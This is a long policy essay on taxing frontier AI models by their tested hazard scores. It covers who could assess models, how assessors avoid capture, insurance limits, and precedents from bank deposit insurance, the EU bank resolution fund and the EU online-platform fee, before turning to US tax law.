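A regulator can still design the hazard tests to keep some useful capabilities out of the tax base, without estimating the safest possible model. A cyber test can score models on producing working attacks instead of finding flaws, and a biology test can leave out questions that any vaccine researcher needs to answer.

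## Who should do the assessing

The assessor has to resist pressure over scores, since developers will push for low ones and a government short of money might prefer high ones. It also has to know frontier models well enough to draw out their full capabilities. Tax agencies, government safety institutes, private auditors and insurers could each do the assessing, but none has everything the job requires.

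| | Tax agency | Safety institute | Private auditor | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill in testing models | little | considerable in the UK | considerable, but in few organisations | little, so it would hire testers |
| Access to the model | would need a new legal right | by agreement | by agreement | as a condition of cover |
| Main threat to independence | interest in revenue | political pressure | developer chooses the auditor | developer chooses the insurer |
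| Secrecy | strict confidentiality laws | government security | varies | varies |
| Speed | slow | can test before release | weeks to months | before cover starts |
| Power to compel | strong for records | weak | none | can refuse cover |

### Tax agencies

Governments already know how to assess, collect and audit taxes, as Faivre and Cen point out, and companies know how to file and pay them. The IRS can summon a company's records and question witnesses, but those powers don't let it run hundreds of simulated attacks with an unreleased model, so the law would have to add that power.

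Expertise is harder to secure by law. Faivre and Cen note that governments often struggle to compete with private companies for AI talent. They would use AI taxes to fund oversight, and that money could pay for better salaries. The legislature should still fix the assessor's budget in advance, because an assessor that kept a share of the tax would gain by giving models higher danger scores.

A tax agency could also use outside experts. The IRS has a panel of outside specialists review the values that taxpayers claim for valuable art. It doesn't tell the panel who the taxpayer is or how the valuation would affect the tax. AI testers could likewise work without knowing the tax rates, but they would usually recognise the model because there are so few frontier developers.

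### Government safety institutes

AISI already does much of the testing a levy would need, including tests on cyber ranges and attacks on safeguards. It is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department, so it ultimately answers to a minister. It works with developers by agreement and has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an additional £120 million for the institute. It also announces £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits may be harmless because the lab's job is to detect biological threats, but a tax assessor could not accept gifts of that size from the companies it assesses.

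The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has been much less stable. Its director resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In June, a House committee had advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By November the centre was still "tiny", had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

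The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department whose officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reporting to the White House would be a serious weakness in a tax assessor. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If a rival of OpenAI then received a higher score, the rival would suspect favouritism even if the scientists had done their work honestly. A fixed term for the director and a budget set several years ahead would make that suspicion easier to answer.

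### What METR could and could not do at Anthropic

The most thorough outside assessment so far came from METR, a private nonprofit. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". METR published its findings on AI research at the company the following month.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. METR took no payment, only free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

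Each assessment would take about 28 person-weeks. A government that assessed ten models a year for three hazards each would need thirty assessments and about 18 full-time specialists. At an assumed $10,000 per person-week, each assessment would cost about $275,000, or 0.14% of model B's $200 million tax bill. Building and running new hazard tests would cost more, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

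Control over the evidence is a bigger problem. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that had informed METR's conclusions. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders to trust METR's judgement.

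Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. An assessor can therefore depend on a company without taking its money. Under a levy, the assessor would need a legal right of access, and there would need to be rules about staff who move between the assessor and the companies.

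METR has still been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a tax tier began at that threshold, a finding of "plausible" would not be enough to determine the tax owed.

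### Promises to hire auditors

More companies have promised to accept outside checks. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent external auditor, and give a board committee oversight of the results.

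The accord is voluntary, though it allows that laws might eventually be sensible. Trump called it morally binding and, according to The Straits Times, was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The accord's auditors would assess whether a company's controls work, which is closer to estimating m, the share of risk that safeguards remove, than to measuring a hazard score. An auditor could find a developer's controls excellent without telling the tax authority how dangerous the model is.

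*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation, including models that only its staff use. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

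Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, where auditors have deeper access and rely less on what companies say. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A levy would therefore have to begin with audits that can't rule out deception, and it would give companies a strong new reason to deceive. Penalties and unannounced retests would have to partly compensate for the audits' weakness.

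They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes, so each finding should list the conditions under which it holds. They propose that a nonprofit body supervise the auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation, like the one that oversees US financial auditors. The paper's many contributors include people from METR and an AI insurance company, which could benefit from more demand for audits. Even so, the limits they describe are a reason not to base a large tax bill on today's audits.

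### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required highly polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a customer.

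The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half continued as before. For the others, the experiment assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where a factory would also want its reading to be if its tax jumped at the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. More honest measurement also led their factories to cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others.

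The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the central payment or the repeat visits. It still gives a strong reason not to let an AI developer choose and pay its own assessor. A government could instead charge every covered developer a fixed fee and assign testers by lottery.

Some features of Gujarat's system would be hard to copy for AI. Engineers could remeasure a chimney with standard instruments, and a large discrepancy was good evidence of a false report. But two honest AI testers can get different scores because one used a better scaffold. Gujarat also had many auditors to assign, whereas only a handful of organisations can test frontier models, and a lottery between two or three of them would do little to prevent cosy relationships with developers. Anthropic paid METR nothing but still controlled access and publication,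 a problem that Gujarat's reform did not address.

### Private certifiers

Some scholars would have several private assessors compete. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

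Ball argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competing bodies could try different methods. Ball would also regulate the company as a whole, because developers adjust their models almost every week. But if competing certifiers set the tax, developers would look for the one that gave the lowest scores, much as Gujarat's factories did. Ball includes safeguards against this "race to the bottom", though developers would gain much more from finding a lenient certifier if each point were worth $5 million.

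Ball's opt-in design could still work if developers that refused certification paid tax on the top score, as those that refuse testing do. Developers that accepted would pay tax on the score measured by a certifier they had not chosen. Certifiers could then compete for accreditation by being more accurate in repeat tests.

### Why an insurer's premium would be too low

An insurer has an advantage over an auditor because it loses its own money if it underestimates a risk. It could refuse to cover a developer that withheld its model from testing. For ordinary harms, such as a faulty AI agent deleting a customer's records, premiums should become more accurate as claims accumulate.

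This doesn't work for a catastrophe. An insurance premium has to cover expected claims and the cost of keeping enough capital to pay them:

premium ≈ (chance of loss × size of loss) + (cost of capital × capital held)

Suppose a million drivers each have a 5% chance of a $10,000 accident in a year. Claims will average about $500 a driver. Because the accidents are independent, total claims will almost always fall within about $6.5 million of the expected $500 million. The insurer can cover that variation with a reserve of only $6.50 a driver.

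Model B's tax implies a 0.02% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or an expected loss of $200 million. An insurer that promised to pay in full would need about $1 trillion available, which is more than any insurer could raise. Even if investors would risk that much for 5% a year, the premium would be over $50 billion, about 250 times the expected loss and more than any developer could pay.

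Insurers therefore limit what they will pay. Weil puts the current limit at $10 billion, which makes the expected payout on B's catastrophe $2 million a year. A premium based on that payout would reflect 1% of the expected harm, and the insurer would have no financial reason to care about the other 99%.

Insurers would not learn the right price from experience either, because one that undercharged by a factor of ten could still profit every year for a decade. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.02% a year, there is a 99.8% chance that ten years pass without one. If the true annual chance is ten times as high, there is still a 98% chance.

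### Making developers insure each other

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that the rest of the industry cover catastrophic damages that the responsible company cannot pay, much as state guaranty funds protect customers when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on its own riskiness, just as a bank's deposit insurance charges depend on the bank's risk.

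Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from compute, parameter count and AI revenue. This would bring back the problem the capability levy is meant to solve. Suppose model C causes $500 billion in damage and its developer can pay only $20 billion, leaving $480 billion to be split between the developers of models A and B. If compute alone determined their shares, the developer of A, which is harmless, would owe $411 billion and B's developer would owe $69 billion. If the shares followed hazard points above 20, B's developer would owe all $480 billion.

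Friedman mainly hopes that shared liability would make companies watch each other. Rival developers are among the few people who can recognise a weak test or an implausibly low score. They could also agree on safety standards and share tools for controlling their models. But a company would gain from exaggerating how dangerous a rival's models are if that reduced its own share, so its evidence should prompt a check of the rival's score rather than determine it.

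Companies might also take more risks if others would pay for their failures. Friedman would reduce this danger by requiring the responsible company to spend all its own money first, or by treating the others' payments as loans. The pool would still have a limit. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If all frontier developers together could pay $2 trillion, they would cover one eighth of that. A levy that raised a few hundred million dollars a year could not compensate the victims either.

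### The right to see a secret test

A taxpayer can normally see the reasons for a tax bill and dispute them. A developer taxed on its model's test results has good reason to want the same right, since faulty questions like those OpenAI found in a software test could add millions to its bill.

A developer that sees the test questions can train its next model to fail them, and some biology tasks are dangerous to reveal. Suppose the assessor has 400 secret tasks and its scores have an error of 5 points, almost all of it from the choice of tasks. If four appeals each reveal 50 tasks and the assessor retires them, 200 remain and the error rises to about 7.1 points for every developer.

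Under a workable rule, the assessor would give the developer its score on each group of tasks, the marking scheme, and details of the tools and computing budget the testers used. An independent expert with security clearance could inspect the tasks on the developer's behalf at the assessor's premises. The expert could report, for example, that 12 of 50 tasks were faulty without revealing what they were. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement to protect companies' secrets, in which some auditors would read sensitive material only on site.

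Under this arrangement, the developer could not discuss a task with the expert, even though it may know better than the expert why its model passed. The developer could at least ask a second laboratory to repeat the test with different secret tasks. If the two scores were close, faults in individual tasks would matter less.

Secrecy also makes it harder to improve the tests. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about auditing where there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might escape human control. Other researchers need to see the evidence to develop those methods. This objection is weaker for hacking tests on a practice network, where a tester can record whether the model broke in. Assessors could publish cyber tasks once they stop using them, but they could never safely publish some of the biology tasks.

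The assessor would also be a target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and spent the credits on it. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A tax assessor might hold weapons-related tests and models without safeguards, so even a near miss would be more alarming. This risk is a reason to use government facilities, or private testers who work inside them.

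### Would developers stop cooperating?

Developers now give AISI access partly because it helps them find problems before attackers do. If AISI also set their taxes, a developer that disclosed a better way to elicit its model's abilities might raise its own score by 5 points and owe $25 million more in tax. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) already describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

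Compulsory access would replace some of what developers now provide voluntarily. The law can require a developer to hand over a model, its tools and its test records, but it is much harder to compel engineers to share useful techniques. Assessors would therefore lose the most in elicitation, where a developer's help matters most.

Under voluntary access, however, METR had to accept redactions and a cancelled check, and had to consider whether criticism would jeopardize its future access. Mowshowitz endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to obtain the full evidence. A legal right of access would at least let an assessor publish an unwelcome finding without worrying about losing access.

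American aviation dealt with a similar conflict by having one agency collect reports of mistakes and another penalize them. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have been able to report to NASA instead, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. AI developers could rarely report anonymously, since the details would usually identify them. But if a developer reported a new method of eliciting a hidden capability, a research team could keep the report out of the current tax assessment and add the method to everyone's tests the following year. The developer would then be no worse off than rivals with the same hidden capability.

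The government would sometimes know that a model was more dangerous than the score used to tax it suggested. It could still act on that knowledge through safety law, and it would be worse off if the developer had told it nothing.

### One body to test, another to certify, a third to collect

Separating testing from setting the tax would let each organisation do the work it does best. For model B, a lottery would assign a test team from the safety institute or an accredited private laboratory, and a central fund would pay the team a fixed fee. The team would report a score of 60 with an error of 5 points and describe its methods, but it would have no say over the tax.

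A separate certification board would then check that the team had followed the rules and give the developer two weeks to correct factual errors. The board would issue a certificate for a named version of the model, with a score or tier and an expiry date. Narrow, published rules would leave the board less room for favouritism. Whether a legislature may delegate that judgement to the board is a legal question.

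The tax agency would apply the rate, collect the $200 million and use its existing powers to inspect records. If it found that customers had received a stronger version than the one on the certificate, it would order a new test rather than set a score itself. Research staff at the institute would work separately from the tax testers to protect voluntary cooperation.

The board would need a few experts of its own, or it would approve whatever the testers sent. It could also order a second test of a random quarter of models. Even if a full hazard test cost about $2.75 million, ten times the estimate for METR's assessment, a second test of model B would cost only 1.4% of the model's tax. Finding enough skilled people for both organisations without hiring most of them from the developers would be harder than paying for the tests.

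In the UK, AISI could supply the first test teams while a new board certified the results. The US centre would need stable leadership and protection from the White House before it could test models for tax purposes. Until then, accredited private laboratories would be the better choice in the US, provided developers did not choose which laboratory tested their models.

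## Existing levies set by a regulator's assessment of risk

Governments already charge some companies according to an official assessment of their risk. The United States sets banks' deposit insurance premiums partly from supervisors' ratings, and the EU's Single Resolution Fund has collected contributions that rise with a bank's measured risk. The EU also charges large online platforms a fee based on user numbers. Although users are easier to count than danger is to measure, the companies still went to court over how officials chose the counting method. The three charges pay for deposit insurance, a bank rescue fund and platform supervision, so none is purely a corrective tax.

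### US deposit insurance premiums

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US government agency, repays depositors up to $250,000 each when a bank fails. Insured banks pay for this through premiums:

annual premium = rate × (average total assets − average tangible equity)

Tangible equity is the shareholders' stake excluding items such as goodwill, so the base is roughly what the bank owes to others. The rate depends on risk. Under the CAMELS rating system, examiners grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall grade on the same scale.

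For banks with at least $10 billion in assets, the FDIC combines these grades with financial ratios in a scorecard. The grades make up 30% of a performance score, measures of how well the bank could withstand losses on its assets 50%, and measures of how well it could withstand a loss of funding 20%. The FDIC then multiplies the performance score by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 that reflects how much a failure would cost the fund. The total score runs from 30 to 90, and a formula converts it to a rate:

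rate = lowest rate + (1.4245 × (score ÷ 100)³ − 0.0385) × (highest rate − lowest rate)

Under the schedule that took effect in January 2023, the initial rates range from 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The table applies them to a bank with a base of $100 billion.

| Total score | Initial rate | Annual premium | Premium if the FDIC adds 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.0 basis points | $50m | $75m |
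| 45 | 7.5 basis points | $75m | $123m |
| 60 | 12.3 basis points | $123m | $202m |
| 75 | 20.2 basis points | $202m | $320m |

The charge rises with the score without sudden jumps. At a score of 60, one more point costs this bank about $4 million a year. According to the FDIC's *Assessments, Large Bank Pricing*, the agency can then adjust the initial rate for the bank's unsecured debt, its holdings of other banks' debt, and its brokered deposits, which it obtains through middlemen.

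The last column shows the limit of the FDIC's discretion. The agency can raise or lower a large bank's score by up to 15 points if the scorecard misses something important. *Assessment Rate Adjustment Guidelines for Large and Highly Complex Institutions* (2011) describes how it makes these changes. A 2010 FDIC board memo had proposed keeping only a "limited adjustment". The agency used this power sparingly at first. The FDIC's *Large and Highly Complex Bank Total Score Adjustments* shows no more than five adjustments in force in any quarter from mid-2011 to early 2015, out of roughly a hundred large banks. Every increase was 5 points, and the largest reduction was 10.

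Banks can object to an adjustment. In 2020 one bank asked the FDIC to withdraw a 5-point increase based on its collateralised loan obligations, which are securities backed by pools of company loans. The bank argued that the FDIC's "higher-risk" label did not match the portfolio's risk of loss. The FDIC refused because the bank's score had not fully reflected how concentrated the bank was in higher-risk assets compared with other large banks. Another bank complained that the scorecard overstated how much the fund would lose if the bank failed.

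A bank that disputes its risk assignment has 90 days from the invoice to request a review, and can then take the result to the FDIC's Assessment Appeals Committee within 30 days. It must contest its CAMELS ratings separately, with the agency that gave them. An AI levy could likewise have one appeal about the test and another about the bill. Most disputes over premiums end inside the FDIC, so US courts have shaped the premiums much less than EU courts have shaped the two European charges.

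### How well premiums tracked bank failures

The FDIC has many bank failures to learn from, including nearly 500 in the US between 2008 and 2013. The FDIC's *Assessments* (2016) describes how the agency had until then sorted small banks into risk categories by their capital and supervisory ratings. The agency replaced this system with a statistical model of a bank's chance of failing within three years, based on data going back to 1985.

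Large banks fail too rarely for this method to work well, so the FDIC fitted its large-bank scorecard partly to its own experts' ranking of the banks at the end of 2009. According to the 2010 memo, the FDIC also wanted to charge banks for risk when they took it on, and to distinguish between them in good years by how they would fare in bad ones.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, was a hard test of that aim. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, kept the bank's overall grade at 2 until August 2022, then lowered it to 3. It was still planning to lower the grade for interest-rate risk when the bank failed. The bank's capital ratios left out unrealised losses on its bonds, and depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day. Any premium increase from the weaker overall grade would have come less than a year before the failure. The FDIC keeps individual ratings and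 rates confidential, so outsiders can't check whether individual failed banks had paid higher premiums.

Even if the rates were known, one failure would be weak evidence of whether the price was right. The FDIC first estimated that this failure would cost its fund about $20 billion. Under the 2023 schedule, a bank with an assessment base of $200 billion would pay between $100 million and $640 million a year. If premiums are meant to equal expected losses, those amounts imply a yearly chance of failure between 0.5% and 3.2%, and a bank at either end of that range could fail in any given year.

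After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, the FDIC imposed a special charge on other banks to recover the cost of protecting the two banks' uninsured depositors, which it put at $16.3 billion. It based the charge on each bank's uninsured deposits above $5 billion and ignored the risk scores, so the banks that benefited most from the rescue paid for it, whether or not they were the riskiest.

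### The Single Resolution Fund

The Single Resolution Fund helps pay for dealing with failing banks in the euro area and the other countries in the EU's banking union. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, calculates what each bank owes. It starts with the bank's liabilities, leaves out its own funds and insured deposits, and multiplies the result by a risk factor between 0.8 and 1.5. The factor combines indicators of the bank's risk exposure, its funding and its importance to the financial system, along with others that the Board chooses. The Board then divides an annual target among the banks:

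contribution = annual target × (size × risk factor) ÷ (sum of size × risk factor for all banks)

The bank with the lowest combined risk score gets a factor of 0.8 and the one with the highest gets 1.5. The rest fall between them in proportion to their scores. Suppose three equally large banks have risk scores of 200, 400 and 800 and must pay €30 million between them. The middle bank has a factor of about 1.03 and owes €9.3 million. If the riskiest bank's score rises to 1,000, the middle bank's factor falls to 0.975 and its bill to €8.9 million, although the bank itself hasn't changed. The bank can't check either bill without information about its competitors, and the law treats much of that information as a business secret.

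The German bank Landesbank Baden-Württemberg and two others challenged their 2017 contributions. The General Court, which hears such cases first, annulled the contributions in September 2020 and declared the rules behind them partly unlawful. The court called the calculation "inherently opaque" in its press release, *The General Court annuls the decision of the Single Resolution Board* (2020).

In *Commission v Landesbank Baden-Württemberg and Single Resolution Board* (2021), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, set aside that judgment and took a less strict view of what a bank must be told. It still annulled the German bank's bill because the Single Resolution Board had not given adequate reasons. The Board did not have to give a bank all the data needed to repeat the calculation. But it sorts banks into groups on each indicator, and it should have provided the groups' boundaries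 and anonymous summary data so that a bank could check whether it was in the right group. The Board noted that the ruling restored the legality of the calculation rules.

Banks then won cases about the total to be collected. Agence Europe's *General Court annuls Single Resolution Board's decision* reports that the court annulled seven banks' 2021 contributions because the Board had not properly explained that year's target. In January 2024 the court annulled three more 2021 contributions for inadequate reasons, according to *General Court of EU annuls three decisions on bank contributions*. Four months later it found the calculation of a 2022 contribution unlawful, as *EU General Court annuls Hypo Vorarlberg Bank's ex ante contributions* reports. A Dutch bank waited until February 2025 for a judgment on its 2018 contribution. A frontier AI model would be long obsolete after seven years, though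 copies of its weights might still be in use.

The Commission has since simplified the rules. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/440* (2026) removes a risk indicator that compared a bank's loss-absorbing funds with a required minimum. Later legislation had tailored that minimum to each bank, so the indicator was no longer comparable across banks. A hazard test would have a similar problem if testers adapted it to each model. The regulation also sets a deadline for correcting the data used to calculate a bill. For a 2026 decision, the bank and the authority both have until January 31, 2031.

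From 2027, some investment firms will pay a levy based only on their size, unless they show that the full risk calculation would cost them less. Only firms with low measured risk have a reason to request that calculation. The authority can't use it to charge riskier firms more, except where supervisors have applied the stricter banking rules to them.

Banks stopped owing regular contributions to the rescue fund in 2024 because it had reached its target of 1% of insured deposits. That makes sense for a rescue fund, but a corrective tax has to continue as long as the taxed activity imposes risk on others.

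### The EU's fee on large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission supervises them and recovers its costs through an annual fee. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) divides the estimated cost for the following year roughly like this:

fee before the cap ≈ total cost × (users × share of year covered) ÷ (sum of users × share of year covered for all services)

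No provider pays more than 0.05% of its group's worldwide profit. A provider whose group makes a profit of €2 billion therefore pays at most €1 million, a provider whose group makes a loss pays nothing, and the remaining providers cover the difference.

The fee raises little money by the standards of the companies that pay it. The Commission charged €54.8 million in 2025 and was supervising 24 services at the end of that year, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). It overestimated its 2025 supervision costs by €15.7 million and will deduct the surplus from its estimate for 2027.

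Meta and TikTok sued over how the Commission counted users for the first fees, in 2023. Providers publish their own user figures, but they had used different methods, and some claimed confidentiality. The Commission instead relied on two outside data companies, SensorTower and Similarweb. It applied a common method to every service and attached a description of the method to each provider's bill.

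In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (September 2025), the General Court approved the use of a common method for counting users but annulled the bills. The court accepted that the Commission had reason to doubt whether the providers' figures were consistent. The fee depends on how each service's user numbers compare with the others', so equal treatment was a good reason to count every service's users in the same way. The Commission also did not have to prefer the providers' data to outside estimates.

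The Commission's mistake was to attach its method for counting users to individual bills. The law requires it to set out the detailed method in a delegated act, a general rule that it can adopt only after consulting national experts. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can then block the rule. The General Court held that counting users was an "essential and indispensable" part of setting the fee, so the method had to go through these checks.

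The Commission argued that a detailed rule might need updating every year as better ways of estimating user numbers appeared. The court was not persuaded that this method was too detailed for a delegated act. It also rejected an argument about business secrets, because the description attached to the bills contained no confidential data.

TikTok did not get an immediate refund. The court found no error in TikTok's duty to pay and worried that refunds would leave the Commission unable to supervise the platforms, so it kept the annulled decision in effect until the Commission corrects the defect. The Commission has 12 months from the judgment becoming final to do so. The Court of Justice's press release, *The General Court annuls the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025), reports the same result for Meta.

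The Commission first called the necessary change a "purely formal correction", according to PYMNTS's *EU Court Tells Commission to Redraft Digital Services Act Fee Rules* (2025). It then appealed both rulings. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment* dates the Meta appeal to November 20, 2025, and MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reports both appeals. An appeal keeps a judgment from becoming final, so the 12 months had not begun when the Commission reported in March 2026. By then, eleven cases about the fee were pending, including challenges from Google, Amazon and Zalando. The 2023 regulation was still in force in July 2026. All providers still paid the 2025 fee on time.

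The fee now applies to an AI service, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The amount will depend on ChatGPT's number of users and its provider's profit, not on what the model can do.

An AI assessor would have to make even more choices than the Commission did, including the tasks, the scaffold and the computing budget. If each new test needed a delegated act, approval could take months while models kept improving. But the court required only "sufficiently detailed elements" of the method. A government could set the scoring formula, the elicitation standard and the way to handle test error in a general rule, and let the assessor replace secret tasks within those limits.

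### Dividing a fixed total

The resolution fund and the platform fee both divide a fixed total, so each payer's share depends only on the relative figures. This is a clear advantage for taxing AI, because comparisons between models are more reliable than individual scores. If a test overstated every model's taxable points by 20%, each developer's share would stay the same.

But a fixed total weakens the incentive to make models safer. Suppose the government always collects $400 million and divides it among developers in proportion to their models' hazard points above 20. Models B and C both score 60, so their developers owe $200 million each. If B's developer lowers its score to 50, its bill falls to $171 million and C's rises to $229 million. B's developer saves $29 million, compared with $50 million under a fixed rate of $5 million a point. If both developers lower their scores to 50, each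 still owes $200 million and neither saves anything. A fixed total is suitable for paying the assessor's costs, but the part of the levy meant to encourage safer models should charge a set amount per point.

A set amount per point would also avoid much of the kind of litigation the resolution fund has faced, since a developer could check its bill without knowing its rivals' scores. If the threshold moved with the highest-scoring model, developers would need those scores to check their bills.

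### What an AI levy would lack

The FDIC can compare its scores with hundreds of failures. If failures were independent, 500 of them would fix the average failure rate to within about 9%. In practice banks fail together in crises, so the true uncertainty is larger, but the agency still has something to test its model against. An AI assessor has no record of catastrophes. When an event has never happened, a standard approximation gives the highest yearly chance that is still plausible:

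95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ years of observation

Observing 20 models for three years each gives 60 model-years. If no catastrophe occurs in that time, the upper limit on the chance of one is 5% per model per year. Model B's $200 million tax assumes a chance of 0.02%, which is 250 times smaller. Confirming a figure that low would take 15,000 model-years without a catastrophe. The assessor could instead use data on smaller incidents or expert rankings, as the FDIC did for large banks, but neither would show whether $5 million a point was the right price.

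There are also too few developers for a regulator to build a scorecard by comparing similar firms. The FDIC insures more than 4,000 banks, and nearly 3,000 paid into the resolution fund. Most of them take deposits and make loans. A few frontier developers with very different models can't provide a stable average or meaningful risk groups. With so few developers, anonymous summaries wouldn't protect their secrets either. If the government published only the $400 million total, B's developer could subtract its own $200 million and, knowing that model A was harmless, work out C's score exactly.

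The platform fee shows that a charge with few payers can work if officials only have to count something ordinary, as they would for a compute tax. A capability levy would have about as few payers as the platform fee, but officials would have to make judgements at least as difficult as those in deposit insurance.

Bank supervisors also know the firms they assess. Examiners have visited US banks for generations, and the largest banks have teams assigned to them all year. They can see loan files, question managers and notice when a bank's answers change. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were unusually thorough for AI but short by the standards of large-bank supervision. Examiners with long experience can still fail to warn in time, as Silicon Valley Bank's ratings showed, and those who stay too long may become sympathetic to the firm.

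A government could start building this experience before it taxed anyone. Examiners could work inside the frontier developers for two or three years and produce trial scores that had no financial consequences. They would learn how much the scores changed when another team repeated the tests, and which later incidents the scores had not predicted. Developers would have less reason to hide capabilities during the trial than under a tax, though they would know that a tax might follow.

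## Whether the law allows a tax whose base a regulator judges

Trial scores would raise few legal problems as long as nobody owed money because of them. Once a score determines a tax bill, a developer can challenge both the type of charge and how much power the legislature gave the assessor. In the United States, Congress could probably enact a capability levy if it set the rate and the limits itself. In the EU, a single member state could veto such a levy. The UK Parliament would mainly need to state clearly what it was delegating.

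### Tax, fee, licence charge or penalty

Model B's developer could owe $200 million as a tax, a fee, a licence charge or a penalty, but US law treats these differently. A tax raises public money and leaves the taxed activity lawful. A fee pays for something the payer receives. A licence charge buys permission to do something otherwise illegal, and a penalty punishes someone for breaking a rule.

A regulator could not impose the levy under its ordinary power to charge fees. In *National Cable Television v. United States* (1974), the Federal Communications Commission had charged cable companies 30 cents a year per subscriber to recover the cost of regulating them. The Supreme Court read the fee statute narrowly, allowing the agency to charge only for the value the companies received. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court repeated the 1974 definition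 of a fee as payment for a benefit "not shared by other members of society". The only such benefit B's developer might get is the test itself. If a full test cost $2.75 million, a fee could cover that amount, and the other $197.25 million would have to be a tax.

The line between a tax and a penalty comes from *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal tax on companies that employed children. Justia's *Purposes of Taxation* lists four features that made the tax a penalty. It came with detailed rules about ages and working hours, took a tenth of a company's net income however slight the violation, applied only to employers who knew that a child was too young, and let Labor Department officers inspect the businesses.

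In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court applied the same approach to a payment owed by people without health insurance and reached the opposite result. The Court upheld the payment as a tax, even though the statute called it a penalty, because it could never exceed the price of insurance, it applied whether or not people knew they were breaking a rule, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collected it. People who paid it also faced no other legal consequence for being uninsured.

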